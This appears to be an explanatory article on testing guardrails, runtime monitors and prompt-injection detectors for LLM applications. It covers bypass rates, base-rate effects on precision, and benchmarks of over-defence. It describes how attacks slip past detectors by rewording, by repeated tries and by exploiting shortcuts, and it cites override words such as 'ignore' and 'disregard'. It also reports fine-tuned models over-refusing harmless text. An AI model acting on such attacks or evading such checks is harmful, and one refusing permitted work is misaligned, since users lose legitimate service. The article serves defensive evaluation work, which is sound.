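# Testing guardrails and runtime monitors of LLM applications for bypass and data exfiltration

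## What do guardrails and runtime monitors check?

An LLM application is a program that uses the output of a large language model (LLM), which generates text in response to text. Many applications also give the model tools, which are functions that let it search a mailbox, open a web page or send an email. An error in the model's text can then lead to a mistaken action, so developers place checks around the model. A guardrail is a check outside the main model that can block or alter its input or output text. A runtime monitor watches the running application's tool calls, data flows and network requests, and can raise an alarm or stop an action. Both often rely on a detector, a classifier or model that scores a text or an action as an attack or as harmless.

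Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. Attackers often use it for exfiltration, which means moving private data out of an application to someone not entitled to it. Testers call it a bypass when a guardrail or monitor fails to flag an attack, even if no harm follows.

### One request through an email assistant

Suppose a user asks an assistant with mailbox access what is in the latest emails about a budget. A search tool fetches the matching emails, and the application passes them to the model with the user's question. The model then writes either an answer or a tool call, such as one that sends specified text to a specified address. The application carries out the call and shows the user a reply. At some point in this process, a request also goes to an outside server. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay et al., 2025) simulated such an assistant for a public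 contest in which 839 participants wrote emails meant to make it send a message the user had not asked for.

A guardrail on the user's message checks only the text the user typed. It can catch a user who tries to override the developer's rules, but it can't detect a hostile email that the application hasn't yet read from the mailbox.

The next place for a check is between the mailbox and the model, where it can scan an email and block it before it reaches the model. The check cannot determine what the model would do with the text, and it must let through many harmless emails that contain instructions, because people often email each other requests.

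An operator who runs an open-weight model can also read the model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. Gupta and Tembey (2026) point out in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* that a monitor lacks this access when it reaches the model only through a vendor's interface.

At the tool call, a guardrail can check a concrete action: the name of the tool, the recipient and the content. The call does not show why the user wanted the action, or whether the user wanted it at all. Many rules at this point also check only the pending call and ignore the steps before it. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes such per-call guardrails, which give a call the same verdict whether or not the assistant has just read a stranger's email.

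A check on the reply can remove a password or a harmful passage before the user reads it, but the assistant may already have sent an email by then. The last check, a filter on outgoing network requests, can block a request based on its destination but usually cannot connect it to the user's question or the incoming email that led to it.

Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari (2026), in *guardscope*, measured how a control's placement affects which actions it checks. They replayed 15 scripted actions, seven of them tool calls, past controls in different positions, and used a sensor in the operating-system kernel to record what happened. One set-up combined the agent's own permission checks with a gateway, a relay that inspects calls to remote tools. It checked every tool call, but the other eight actions, including direct network connections and file writes, took effect unchecked. A control inside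 the kernel checked seven of those eight and none of the tool calls. The kernel could in principle cover more, but the product they tested lacked the necessary hooks. "Checked" in this study means only that an action crossed a point of control, so the counts reveal blind spots but don't measure how good the verdicts were.

### Direct and indirect injection

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts injections by the attacker's access. In a direct injection, the attacker can put text into the user's input. In an indirect injection, the attacker has no contact with the application and plants instructions in content it will later retrieve, such as a web page, a document or an email. To attack the email assistant indirectly, the attacker needs little more than the user's email address.

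Indirect injection works because the model receives everything as one sequence of tokens, which are fragments of words. Gupta and Tembey explain that the developer's rules, the user's question and a stranger's email differ in trust but pass through the same layers of the network. Developers use delimiters and role labels to mark where each one starts and ends. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes these markers as useful engineering practice, but not a hard security boundary like the separation of code and data designed into conventional systems.

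Fine-tuning a model to resist override attempts can teach it to react to their wording, regardless of whether they come from the user or the developer. In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a GPT-3.5 model this way, then placed the same override either in the user's text or in the developer's instructions, where the model should have followed it. The fine-tuned model refused the override 99.8% of the time in the user's text and 99.2% of the time in the developer's instructions. The untuned model refused it 100% and 74% of the time, respectively.

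The same researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, on about 2,300 examples to treat the user's text purely as data. It resisted many attacks of kinds absent from the training set. But when they put a few bland general sentences before the developer's key instruction, the model's success on one attack test fell from 100% to below 50%. Shifting the position numbers of the key instruction, without adding any meaningful words, also weakened the model's resistance. The model had learned to identify the authoritative instruction by its closeness to the start of the text. More training data fixed this shortcut, but Wang and colleagues expect new ones to appear.

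Larger models resist these attacks better but still fail. Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed contest emails against models that came out after the contest and labelled the emails as tool output, a role that these models' training is supposed to rank below the user. GPT-5 mini still made the unauthorised call in 47% of cases, and GPT-5 in about 23%. On the later GPT-5.2, 10 of 500 newly generated attacks (2%) worked, but these had not been refined against the model, so the rate doesn't show how often a persistent attacker could succeed. Labels in general call for caution because a model may distinguish instructions from data internally without acting on the distinction. In *Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a simple classifier trained on a model's activations could tell instructions from data even when content and format changed, but this did not identify which edits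 to the activations would change the model's next action.

### How a check reaches a verdict

The oldest method is a pattern rule, which compares text with a list, such as phrases from known attacks, card number formats, or web addresses that the assistant may open. Kim and colleagues describe such rules as strict but inflexible and labor-intensive. An attacker can get past a list of forbidden phrases by rewording the attack. A list of permitted addresses is harder to bypass because the check rejects any address that isn't on it.

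Small fine-tuned classifiers score text instead of checking it against a list. A typical example is Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, which comes in versions with 22 and 86 million parameters. The classifier splits the text into tokens and computes a probability that the text is malicious. Software then treats the text as an attack if that probability is above a threshold. Mozilla.ai's page *prompt guard* documents a wrapper that passes text whenever "benign" is the more likely of the two labels, which amounts to a threshold of 0.5. Abdelnabi and colleagues used 0.99 for a different classifier, made by Microsoft. The operator chooses the threshold, and a higher one causes fewer false alarms but misses more attacks. Meta's model reads only 512 tokens at a time, so Meta recommends cutting longer text into segments and scanning each. This makes false alarms more likely for a long harmless email,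 since any one of its segments could be flagged.

The "malicious" score has a narrower meaning than the word suggests. Meta's model card, *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M*, defines the label as covering explicit attempts to override earlier instructions, whether or not they are harmful or likely to work. An email that makes a request in a colleague's tone, without openly trying to override any instructions, falls outside this definition.

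A third option is to prompt a second language model to judge whether a text contains an injection. The application then acts on its answer. On the same 25,323 contest emails, all of which had triggered the sending tool, Abdelnabi and colleagues' judge caught 99.4%, while two versions of the Microsoft classifier caught 60.4% and 67.8%. Judges cost more and add delay. They can also be vulnerable to injection themselves, because they are language models reading an attacker's text.

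Checks on tool calls apply to an application's actions. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) distinguishes them by timing: checks before a call determine whether it may proceed, monitoring takes place during execution, and inspection afterwards can only support audit and recovery. For the email assistant, a rule might allow messages only to addresses in the user's contact list. Text classifiers are poor substitutes for such checks. According to *AgentTrust* (2026), Llama Guard, Meta's classifier for harmful content, would classify a command that erases a whole file system based on the words around it, not on the fact that the erasure is irreversible.

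Checks on outgoing data look for personal details or secrets, or restrict where the data may go. Toyoda and colleagues list Presidio, which finds and redacts sensitive content in what an agent sends to its tools. Information-flow tracking, a more ambitious design, labels data by origin or secrecy, keeps the labels with the data as it moves through the system, and checks them before the data leaves.

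### A missed attack, an obedient model, a leak

Tests of these systems often report a single number for three separate events: the detector misses the attack, the model obeys it, and data leaves the system. The contest recorded enough to measure each one separately, because it logged what the model did even when a detector had flagged the email.

In the main phase, participants made about 371,000 submissions. Detectors missed some 180,000 of them. The assistant called the sending tool in 7,200 of those cases, or 4%, and in 3,000 it sent the content the attacker wanted to the intended address. Among the 183,000 submissions that detectors flagged, it called the tool in 34,000, or nearly 19%. Disguising an attack evidently made it less effective. Counting only missed emails would have overstated the danger many times over, while counting only tool calls would have blamed the application for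 attacks that its detectors had caught.

Even a correct tool call was rarely a leak. In three of the contest's four levels the email had to contain one fixed word, which shows that the model obeyed a stranger. Only the remaining level required a profit figure from another message in the mailbox, and only there did private data move. (Routes other than a sent email need tests of their own.)

Gupta and Tembey of the security company Operant AI found that a detector's score also depends on whether the attacks it is tested on succeed. They ran 2,000 injections against each of two open models and tested five detection methods that read the model's internal state. They scored each method by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless text; 0.5 is guessing. On Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where 800 attacks succeeded, PIShield scored 0.898 on the failed attacks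 but 0.637 on the successful ones. Attention Tracker, which measures whether the model's attention drifts away from the user's task, scored 0.691 on the failed attacks and 0.949 on the successful ones. Both scored 0.79 on all attacks together. An overall score therefore depends on how many of the test attacks succeed. Gupta and Tembey tested adaptations of the published methods, so their figures do not rank the originals.

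### Counting the errors

Every item in a test is either an attack or harmless, and the detector either flags it or lets it pass. Suppose a tester sends 200 attacks and 1,000 harmless emails through a detector, with these invented results:

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack** | 160 hits | 40 misses |
| **Harmless** | 20 false alarms | 980 correct passes |

Recall is the share of attacks that the detector catches, here 160 of 200, or 80%. The false-negative rate (FNR) is the share that it misses, here 20%. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless items that it flags, here 20 of 1,000, or 2%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are attacks, here 160 of 180, or about 89%. Precision is the only one of these measures that depends on both rows of the table, so it falls when attacks are rarer than in the test, as they are in most real traffic.

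The older Microsoft classifier in the contest had an FNR of 39.6%, meaning it missed about 10,000 emails that could make the assistant act. Its FPR was 0% on synthetic harmless emails. Abdelnabi and colleagues mention 300 such emails for calibration. If the FPR was measured on those, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%.

Jailbreaks and injections need different test sets because the harmless inputs must be chosen as carefully as the attacks. In a jailbreak, the user works against the developer by trying to get round the safety rules built into the model, while in an indirect injection a third party works against the user. According to the model card for the first version, Meta's *Prompt Guard 86M*, developers want to let users phrase things as they like and filter only explicit violations, whereas third-party text should contain nothing that looks like a prompt and can take a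 stricter filter. A detector that flags every command would be useless on user messages, which are largely commands, but might score very well on a test set whose harmless examples are encyclopedia articles.

Email fits neither description well. Meta assumed that third-party content would contain no prompt-like text, but Abdelnabi and colleagues observe that real emails usually contain instructions. Meta dropped the separate "injection" label in the second version because it found the aim of detecting any text that might cause unintended instruction-following "too broad to be useful". For the email assistant, a fair set of harmless examples has to include real requests from one person to another, in the same tone that the attackers used.

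## What do error rates mean when attacks are rare?

In the invented test above, the tester sent one attack for every five harmless emails, and 89% of the detector's flags were correct. Few mailboxes receive attacks at that rate. If only one email in 1,000 were an attack, and the detector still had a recall of 80% and an FPR of 2%, about 4% of its flags would be correct.

### Precision and the base rate

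Let r be the recall, f the FPR and p the base rate, which is the share of all traffic that is attack traffic. The chance that a randomly chosen email is an attack and gets a flag is rp. The chance that it is harmless and gets a flag anyway is f(1 − p). Precision is the first chance divided by the sum of the two:

precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

Suppose a detector has a recall of 95% and an FPR of 1%, and one email in 1,000 is an attack. Out of a million emails, 1,000 are attacks, and the detector catches 950 of them. It also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless emails. Only 950 of its 10,940 flags, or about 9%, are real attacks. With an FPR of 0.1% it would raise 999 false alarms instead, and precision would be about 49%.

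Better recall barely improves precision. If the first detector caught every attack, its precision would rise from 8.7% to 9.1%. For half of the flags to be real, rp has to equal f(1 − p), so a detector with good recall needs an FPR about as small as the base rate.

The effect of low precision depends on what happens to flagged emails. If a person reviews them, precision is the share of the reviewer's work spent on real attacks. If a guardrail blocks them automatically, users lose 1% of their harmless emails, however rare attacks are. In this example, the guardrail blocks more than ten harmless emails for each attack it stops.

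### The argument in intrusion detection

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this argument to programs that search a computer system's logs for break-ins. He concluded that the false-alarm rate limits the usefulness of such a program. A longer version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), starts with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. The fallacy is to judge the result by the test's 99% accuracy and forget how rare the disease is.

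Axelsson then imagined a small site with a few tens of workstations and one security officer. Its computers write a million log records a day, and two intrusions a day leave traces in ten records each. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events a day, two of them hostile. If a detector caught every intrusion and raised one false alarm per 100,000 harmless events, about two-thirds of its alarms would be genuine. If it caught only 70% of intrusions, the share would still be 58%. But at one false alarm per 1,000 harmless events, the officer would get about 100 false alarms a day, and at most 2% of alarms would be genuine. Axelsson compared published test results with his target of one false alarm per 100,000 events. Several detectors had rates 10 to 1,000 times higher, though a few came close.

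Axelsson acknowledged that the figure of two intrusions a day was an assumption. His estimate of how many false alarms an officer would tolerate was also an assumption, based on research in power stations, paper mills and similar plants because nobody had run such experiments in computer security. The target of one in 100,000 depends on both assumptions, though the formula doesn't. A higher FPR could be acceptable for an LLM application with more attacks or fewer items to check.

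Axelsson also had to decide what counts as one event, and he noted that a different unit might suit a different detector. A guardrail detector may likewise score a segment of an email, a whole email or everything an assistant reads during a task, and its FPR will differ for each.

### Many checks, many attempts

If a harmless task goes through n checks that err independently, each with an FPR of f, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. With 20 checks at an FPR of 1%, false alarms stop about 18% of harmless tasks. To stop only 1% of them, each check would need an FPR of about 0.05%. A second detector that can block on its own adds its false alarms in the same way.

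False positives become a bigger problem when a detector scans a long document in segments. In an example from *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026), a 2,000-word document yields 402 segments, so a false positive rate of 1% per segment would compound to 98% for the whole document. To bring the document's rate down to 1%, the rate per segment would have to be about 0.0025%.

The same sum works in the attacker's favour. An attacker with 50 independent tries against a detector that misses 5% of attacks gets past it at least once about 92% of the time. Even with a miss rate of 1%, the chance is just under 40%. (Getting past the detector is not yet success, as the email contest showed.)

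Real errors are seldom independent. An assistant that calls the same tool 20 times gets 20 outputs in the same format, and a detector that misreads one will probably misread the others. If all 20 outputs were identical, 1% of tasks would fail instead of 18%, but those tasks would fail on every retry. When a 2,000-word document is split into 402 windows, a new one starts about every five words. Neighbouring windows presumably share most of their text, so their errors are also related and the true figure would be lower than 98%.

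Measurements in *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) allow a rough check of whether a detector's errors are independent. Liu ran detectors on 339 harmless tool outputs from 97 tasks, or about 3.5 per task. One detector, PIGuard, flagged 29.5% of the outputs. If those errors were independent, they would stop about 70% of tasks of that length, but they would actually have stopped 59.8%. Unequal task lengths may explain part of the gap, but clustered errors would also lower the share of tasks stopped.

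Attack attempts may not be independent, so an attacker's real chance of success can be higher or lower than 92%. If the detector always gives the same text the same score, sending one email 50 times amounts to a single try. If the 5% of misses all belong to one style of attack that the detector never catches, an attacker who uses that style gets through on the first try, and attackers who use other styles never get through. An attacker who learns from each failure and rewrites the email will do better than the formula predicts. The 92% shows how quickly a small miss rate adds up, but it is a poor forecast for any particular attacker.

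### What a single score can hide

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a detector's recall against its FPR at every threshold. It starts in the corner where the detector flags nothing and ends in the corner where it flags everything. Random flagging gives a straight diagonal between those corners, so a useful detector's curve must lie above it. The area under the curve (AUC) is the AUROC score from the previous section, and its maximum is 1.

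The area under the ROC curve gives equal weight to every FPR from 0% to 100%, but an operator who can tolerate an FPR of at most 1% uses only the leftmost hundredth of the curve. Suppose a detector gives its highest scores to 1% of the harmless texts, then to all the attacks, then to the remaining harmless texts. Its area is 0.99, yet at an FPR of 0.1% it catches no attacks, because any threshold low enough to flag an attack also flags that 1% of harmless texts.

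F1, another common score, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It can be computed from the counts as twice the hits, divided by twice the hits plus the false alarms plus the misses. Researchers often compute it on a test set with about as many attacks as harmless items. Take 1,000 of each and two invented detectors:

| | Recall | FPR | F1 on the balanced test | Precision at one attack in 1,000 | F1 at one attack in 1,000 |
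|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Detector A** | 95% | 1% | 0.97 | 9% | 0.16 |
| **Detector B** | 99% | 5% | 0.97 | 2% | 0.04 |

The two score equally on the balanced test, although B blocks five times as much harmless text. Trained detectors also lose precision when attacks are rare. Shire and Kim (2026) calculated in *PIDS-Bench* that a detector with an F1 of 0.988 would have 89% precision with nine harmless items per attack, but 7% with 999.

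F1 also depends on the chosen threshold. In the tests in *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, the detector's recall was close to 100% almost everywhere at the default threshold of 0.5, but its FPR rose with document length. Its F1 therefore changed while its ability to rank attacks above harmless text stayed high. For this reason, *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) separates how well a detector ranks texts from how good its decisions to allow or block are under a limit on false alarms.

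Recall at a fixed, low false positive rate is a more useful figure for an operator. The tester decides how many false alarms are acceptable, finds the threshold that produces that many, and measures the share of attacks caught at that threshold.

### PromptShield

In *PromptShield*, Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) built a test for injection detectors around this measure. They argued that a deployable detector needs an extremely low FPR because harmless traffic greatly outweighs attacks. They also wanted a detector that a model provider could run on all incoming requests. These requests include ordinary chat and text assembled by applications, which may contain an outsider's instructions. They counted all chat as free of injections because users are unlikely to attack themselves. Their results therefore cover indirect injection but not users who try to override a developer's rules.

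The harmless part of the test combines chat logs with collections of writing, question-answering and programming tasks. The researchers made most of the attacks by inserting instructions into harmless tasks using published templates. To keep training and evaluation data apart, they drew them from different collections and changed the phrases that introduce the inserted instruction. They fine-tuned several language models on 20,000 examples, about half of them attacks, and evaluated these models and five existing detectors on about 24,000 other examples. The table shows recall at four FPRs for two of the fine-tuned models and three existing detectors. "Prompt Guard" is the first version of Meta's classifier.

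| Detector | AUC | 1% FPR | 0.5% FPR | 0.1% FPR | 0.05% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **PromptShield, 8 billion parameters** | 0.998 | 94.8% | 87.8% | 65.3% | 47.5% |
| **PromptShield, 184 million parameters** | 0.976 | 43.2% | 40.5% | 31.5% | 0% |
| **Prompt Guard** | 0.874 | 12.8% | 12.4% | 9.4% | 1.5% |
| **InjecGuard** | 0.765 | 20.4% | 16.3% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| **ProtectAI v2** | 0.705 | 2.0% | 1.3% | 0% | 0% |

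The area under the curve is a poor guide to how many attacks a detector catches at a low FPR. Prompt Guard has a clearly larger area than InjecGuard but catches fewer attacks at an FPR of 1%. At 0.1%, Prompt Guard catches more, so a comparison at "low FPR" needs to state the exact rate. Among the models that Jacob and colleagues trained themselves, one with 751 million parameters had a larger area than a smaller model from the same family (0.985 versus 0.971) but caught fewer attacks at an FPR of 1% (55.6% versus 70.7%).

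At its default threshold of 0.5, Prompt Guard caught 22.8% of the attacks and flagged 2.9% of the harmless texts. Jacob and colleagues had to raise the threshold to 0.99988 to bring the FPR down to about 1%. Meta had reported a recall of 71% at an FPR of 1% on its own data, so recall at a fixed FPR still applies only to the texts it was measured on. After asking Prompt Guard's developers which of its labels to count, Jacob and colleagues used the "jailbreak" label, which came closest to their own definition of an injection.

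The PromptShield models had an advantage in this comparison because they were trained on the same families of attack templates that appeared in the evaluation, although with different phrases and surrounding texts. The largest was also far bigger than its rivals. The 184-million-parameter model is closer to them in size, and it still caught about twice as many attacks as InjecGuard at an FPR of 1%, but it had no usable threshold at 0.05%. Jacob and colleagues left out attacks optimised by computer, longer conversations and tool calls, and they warn that attacks designed to evade their detector could lower its performance.

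At one attack in 1,000, even the best model in the table, the 8-billion-parameter one, would have a precision of only about 9% at an FPR of 1%, 40% at 0.1% and 49% at 0.05%. At an FPR of 0.05%, about half of its flags would be real attacks, but it would miss more than half of all attacks.

### How many harmless items a test needs

Low FPRs are hard to measure because they produce so few false alarms. If the true rate is f, the chance that n independent harmless items all pass is (1 − f)ⁿ. For 3,000 items and a true rate of 0.1%, that chance is about 5%, so a tester who sees no false alarms in 3,000 items can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.1%. In general, when there are no false alarms, the upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of items. No false alarms on Liu's 339 tool outputs would therefore still be consistent with an FPR of almost 0.9%. Confirming Axelsson's one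 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 harmless items with no false alarms.

The same limit applies to attacks. A detector that catches all 50 attacks in a test may still miss up to about 6% of attacks of that kind. Related test items also provide less evidence than unrelated ones. For example, a tester learns much less from 100 rewordings of one email than from 100 different emails.

A few false alarms aren't enough to estimate the rate precisely either. Even if all 24,000 or so items in the PromptShield evaluation had been harmless, an FPR of 0.05% would have meant only 12 false alarms. With 12 observed, the true rate could plausibly lie between about 0.03% and 0.09%. Jacob and colleagues saw some of this instability when they changed which examples they held back during training, with the results varying most at extremely low FPRs.

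### Choosing the threshold before the test

A tester who picks the threshold on the test data makes the detector look better than it is. Suppose the tester scores 1,000 harmless emails and sets the threshold just above the highest score. The measured FPR would be zero for any detector, but a new harmless email from the same source still has about a one in 1,000 chance of scoring higher than all the others. The bias grows if the tester tries many detectors or settings and reports the best one.

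Jacob and colleagues set every detector's thresholds on the evaluation data. This treats the detectors alike, but an operator could not have chosen those thresholds in advance. Jacob and colleagues write that they should have used separate validation data and recommend that others do so. Liu also chose thresholds on the harmless items used for the evaluation, and says that this favours the detectors. Problems with evaluation are common in the wider field. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) describes ten pitfalls that are widespread even in papers at top security conferences.

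Separate data solves the problem only if it resembles the traffic the detector will be used on. Jacob and colleagues set a threshold that flagged 0.05% of harmless application text and then applied it to chat. A model whose training data included chat flagged 0.06% of it, while one trained only on application text flagged 0.32%, more than six times the intended rate. Retraining can also change which threshold works best. Shire and Kim trained one detector five times with different random starting points, and the best threshold on their validation data ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. An operator who updates a detector but keeps the old threshold may get a very different number of false alarms.

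## How often do injection detectors block harmless text?

A detector can have a low false positive rate on ordinary chat and still flag much of the harmless text that looks like an attack, such as a question about how prompt injection works or a colleague's note to ignore last week's budget. This error is called over-defence. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) warns that a test with only attacks and ordinary text may miss over-defence and make a detector look strong.

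Researchers suspect that detectors learn shortcuts from their training texts, which are labeled "attack" or "harmless". If the word "ignore" occurs in many attacks but few harmless texts, a detector can get most labels right by reacting to that word. Sentence forms common in attacks, such as commands or requests to play a role, can become shortcuts in the same way.

### NotInject

Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, built a test set called NotInject to measure over-defence. They compared word counts from a collection of attacks and a collection of ordinary requests to find words that ranked much higher among the attacks. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, removed irrelevant candidates, and three people with security expertise scored the rest, which produced a list of 113 trigger words.

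GPT-4o-mini then wrote 339 harmless sentences containing these trigger words: 113 with one, 113 with two and 113 with three. Li and Liu reviewed them all by hand. The topics include everyday questions, programming and fiction, and some sentences are in languages other than English.

The table shows how several detectors performed on NotInject, on ordinary harmless text and on attacks. The first two columns give false positive rates (FPRs), calculated from the accuracies Li and Liu reported.

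| Detector | FPR on NotInject | FPR on ordinary text | Recall on attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prompt Guard, first version** | 99.1% | 73.2% | 97.1% |
| **Deepset** | 94.7% | 65.9% | 91.5% |
| **Fmops** | 94.4% | 65.4% | 93.5% |
| **ProtectAI v2** | 43.4% | 13.8% | 48.6% |
| **GPT-4o as a judge** | 13.3% | 9.2% | 79.1% |
| **InjecGuard** | 12.7% | 14.3% | 77.4% |
| **Lakera Guard** | 12.4% | 9.1% | 53.2% |
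| **Llama Guard 3** | 0.3% | 4.8% | 28.3% |

The first three detectors also flagged most ordinary text, so trigger words can't be their only problem. Prompt Guard's 73% is far above the 2.9% that Jacob and colleagues measured on other texts, but they counted only its "jailbreak" label. If Li and Liu also counted its "injection" label, that could explain much of the gap.

NotInject contains no attacks, so a detector that never flags anything would score 100%. This makes random guessing, which would score 50%, a poor baseline, though Li and Liu use it. Llama Guard 3 came close to a perfect score, with one false alarm in 339 sentences, but it missed 72% of the attacks in the other test sets. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports similarly low false alarm rates for newer guardrails that screen for unsafe content. Among these, LLaDA-Guard flagged nothing in NotInject, and Granite flagged 1.8%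 of the sentences with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three, as expected if the shortcut explanation is right.

### PIGuard's training remedy

InjecGuard, in the table above, is Li and Liu's own detector. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) renamed it in *PIGuard*, the conference version of the paper. They trained it on about 61,000 harmless texts and 16,000 attacks, mostly from public datasets. To find its biases, they then tested it on every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token it flagged showed a bias. They had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless texts containing random combinations of the flagged tokens, then retrained the detector from scratch with those texts added.

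The remedy lowered the FPR on NotInject from 35.7% to 12.7% and raised recall on attacks from 76.0% to 77.4%. An established method against shortcuts lowered the FPR about as much but reduced recall to 65.5%. Extra attack examples could make over-defence worse. Before the remedy was applied, adding generated attacks in under-represented formats such as emails and spreadsheets raised recall by about six percentage points but raised the FPR on NotInject by eleven.

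Li and colleagues describe PIGuard as 30.4% better than the best existing model. In the 2024 version of their paper, the figure was 30.8%. That was the relative gain over ProtectAI v2 in the average of the accuracies on NotInject, ordinary text and attacks. On the same average, the detector scored about six percentage points higher than Lakera's commercial product and two lower than GPT-4o.

The remedy used no sentences from NotInject, but the same model generated its training texts, following the same recipe of one, two or three suspicious words per text. PIGuard may therefore do better on NotInject than on other harmless text. It flagged 29.5% of the harmless tool outputs in Liu's test. Li and Liu themselves warn that NotInject may understate over-defence in specialised fields such as healthcare and finance.

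### Words, subjects and positions

*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested the shortcut explanation by removing the trigger words from 113 harmless prompts, each of which contained three, to see whether the false alarms would stop. ProtectAI v2's false positive rate fell from 53.9% to 23.8%, and Prompt Guard 2's from 11.5% to 1.7%. Lakera Guard's fell only from 58.5% to 47.7%, and Deepset's hardly changed.

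Li and colleagues call this causal evidence that detectors react to surface patterns. It is good evidence for ProtectAI and Prompt Guard 2, but Lakera Guard still flagged almost half of the prompts without their trigger words, compared with 9.1% of ordinary harmless prompts. Something else about these sentences must also matter, possibly odd phrasing left by deleting words.

The Lakera result also conflicts with the earlier one. An FPR of 12.4% on all of NotInject amounts to 42 false alarms. Even if all 42 had been among the 113 sentences with three trigger words, the FPR on those sentences would have been only 37%. Lakera may have changed its service between the tests, or the tests may have used different settings.

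Models fine-tuned to refuse injections themselves, instead of relying on a separate detector, can learn other shortcuts. In the same study, researchers tested such models by putting two harmless exam questions into one prompt. A Llama 3 model fine-tuned with a method called StruQ refused 6% of the first questions and 90% of the second, while the original model refused 0.5% and 4%. Attack examples in training data often place the hostile instruction late in the prompt, which probably taught the model to refuse whatever comes second.

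*The Autonomy Tax* (2026) found that a text's subject can also affect whether a model refuses it. On 61 harmless samples, models trained with StruQ refused about 70% of texts with trigger words, whatever the subject. Models trained with SecAlign refused 3% to 7% of such texts in general contexts but 45% to 65% when the text was about security.

### PIDS-Bench

Sentences written around a list of trigger words may differ from what people type. Shire and Kim therefore assembled 1,472 harmless prompts for PIDS-Bench. They took 872 from three public collections of conversations and instructions, selecting them by topics such as security, system prompts and prompt design. They wrote the other 600 to resemble attacks as closely as possible without containing one. These are split equally among eight kinds of text, including security lessons, guardrail design, role-play and technical documentation.

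To check the labels, the first author reviewed 200 of the prompts and judged 197 to be harmless. A second annotator, who saw neither the original labels nor any detector's verdicts, agreed on 199 of the 200. Mislabelled attacks are therefore too rare to explain the high false-positive rates that follow, although both annotators worked on the project. They agreed only about three-quarters of the time on whether a prompt was related to security. The first author, who applied the broader standard, counted 129 of the 200 as related, so a good part of the set is closer to ordinary text.

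Shire and Kim tested seven detectors. They trained three of them: two neural networks, DeBERTa and DistilBERT, and a simpler model that weighs individual words and word pairs. They repeated the training five times with different random starting points and averaged the results. The other four were existing products, run with default settings. In the table, F1 comes from a separate test with roughly equal numbers of attacks and ordinary harmless prompts.

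| Detector | F1 | FPR on public prompts | FPR on written prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DeBERTa** | 0.988 | 31.4% | 48.1% |
| **DistilBERT** | 0.983 | 46.1% | 48.4% |
| **Word-based model** | 0.966 | 46.2% | 33.2% |
| **ProtectAI v2** | 0.904 | 8.3% | 41.0% |
| **DeBERTa-PI** | 0.804 | 82.5% | 77.3% |
| **Llama Guard 3 1B** | 0.569 | 23.7% | 9.7% |
| **Prompt Guard 2 86M** | 0.539 | 10.2% | 22.3% |

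DeBERTa had the best F1 and flagged 1.2% of ordinary harmless prompts, but its false positive rate on the public prompts was about 25 times as high. ProtectAI v2 had a much lower false positive rate on those prompts and still caught 86% of attacks in the ordinary test. Its training data are not public and may include some of the same collections.

Llama Guard and Prompt Guard 2 had lower false positive rates on the whole set than the detectors Shire and Kim trained, so Shire and Kim suspect that training specifically on injections causes over-defence. This comparison is weak evidence because both products caught fewer than half of the attacks, and a detector that flags little text will also produce few false positives. Meta also trained Prompt Guard 2 to detect attempts to override instructions, so it is hardly a general safety classifier.

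The evidence that detectors rely on shortcuts is more direct. In the word-based model, "disregard", "system" and "instructions" were among the security terms that pushed a prompt most strongly towards the attack label. Words for overriding instructions also occurred in 23% of the harmless public prompts. DeBERTa flagged 59% of the public prompts that assigned a role, set up an imaginary situation or asked for a command to be run, compared with 25% of the others. DeBERTa flagged 72% of harmless prompts from the set when Shire and Kim wrapped them in JSON, a data format that many tools return.

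Detectors can wrongly flag text that has nothing to do with computers. DistilBERT and the word-based model each flagged about 25% of harmless legal texts from European Court of Human Rights material, but almost no harmless medical texts. DistilBERT's rate varied widely between training runs.

Shire and Kim caution that PIDS-Bench is a stress test and does not estimate the everyday false positive rate (FPR), which depends on how often an application receives text of this kind. If DeBERTa flags 31.4% of such text and 1.2% of other harmless text, its overall FPR would be about 1.5% for an assistant where 1% of harmless traffic resembles the public prompts, and about 16% for a security help desk where half does.

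The earlier figures for DeBERTa's precision, 0.893 at nine harmless prompts per attack and 0.070 at 999, assume ordinary harmless traffic. Harmless prompts that resemble attacks would lower them further.

### Choosing a higher threshold

Shire and Kim searched for a threshold at which their three trained detectors would keep an F1 of at least 0.95 and flag at most 10% of the public prompts. They found none in any of the five training runs. Among thresholds that met the F1 requirement, the lowest false positive rate averaged 22.6% for DeBERTa, 24.1% for the word-based model and 27.7% for DistilBERT.

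Raising the threshold slightly does little to reduce false positives because the detectors give many harmless prompts very high scores. In one DeBERTa run, 32% of all the harmless stress prompts scored at least 0.9. Shire and Kim's conclusion that no threshold can recover these prompts is too strong, because attacks may score even higher. In the PromptShield test, Prompt Guard needed a threshold far above 0.9.

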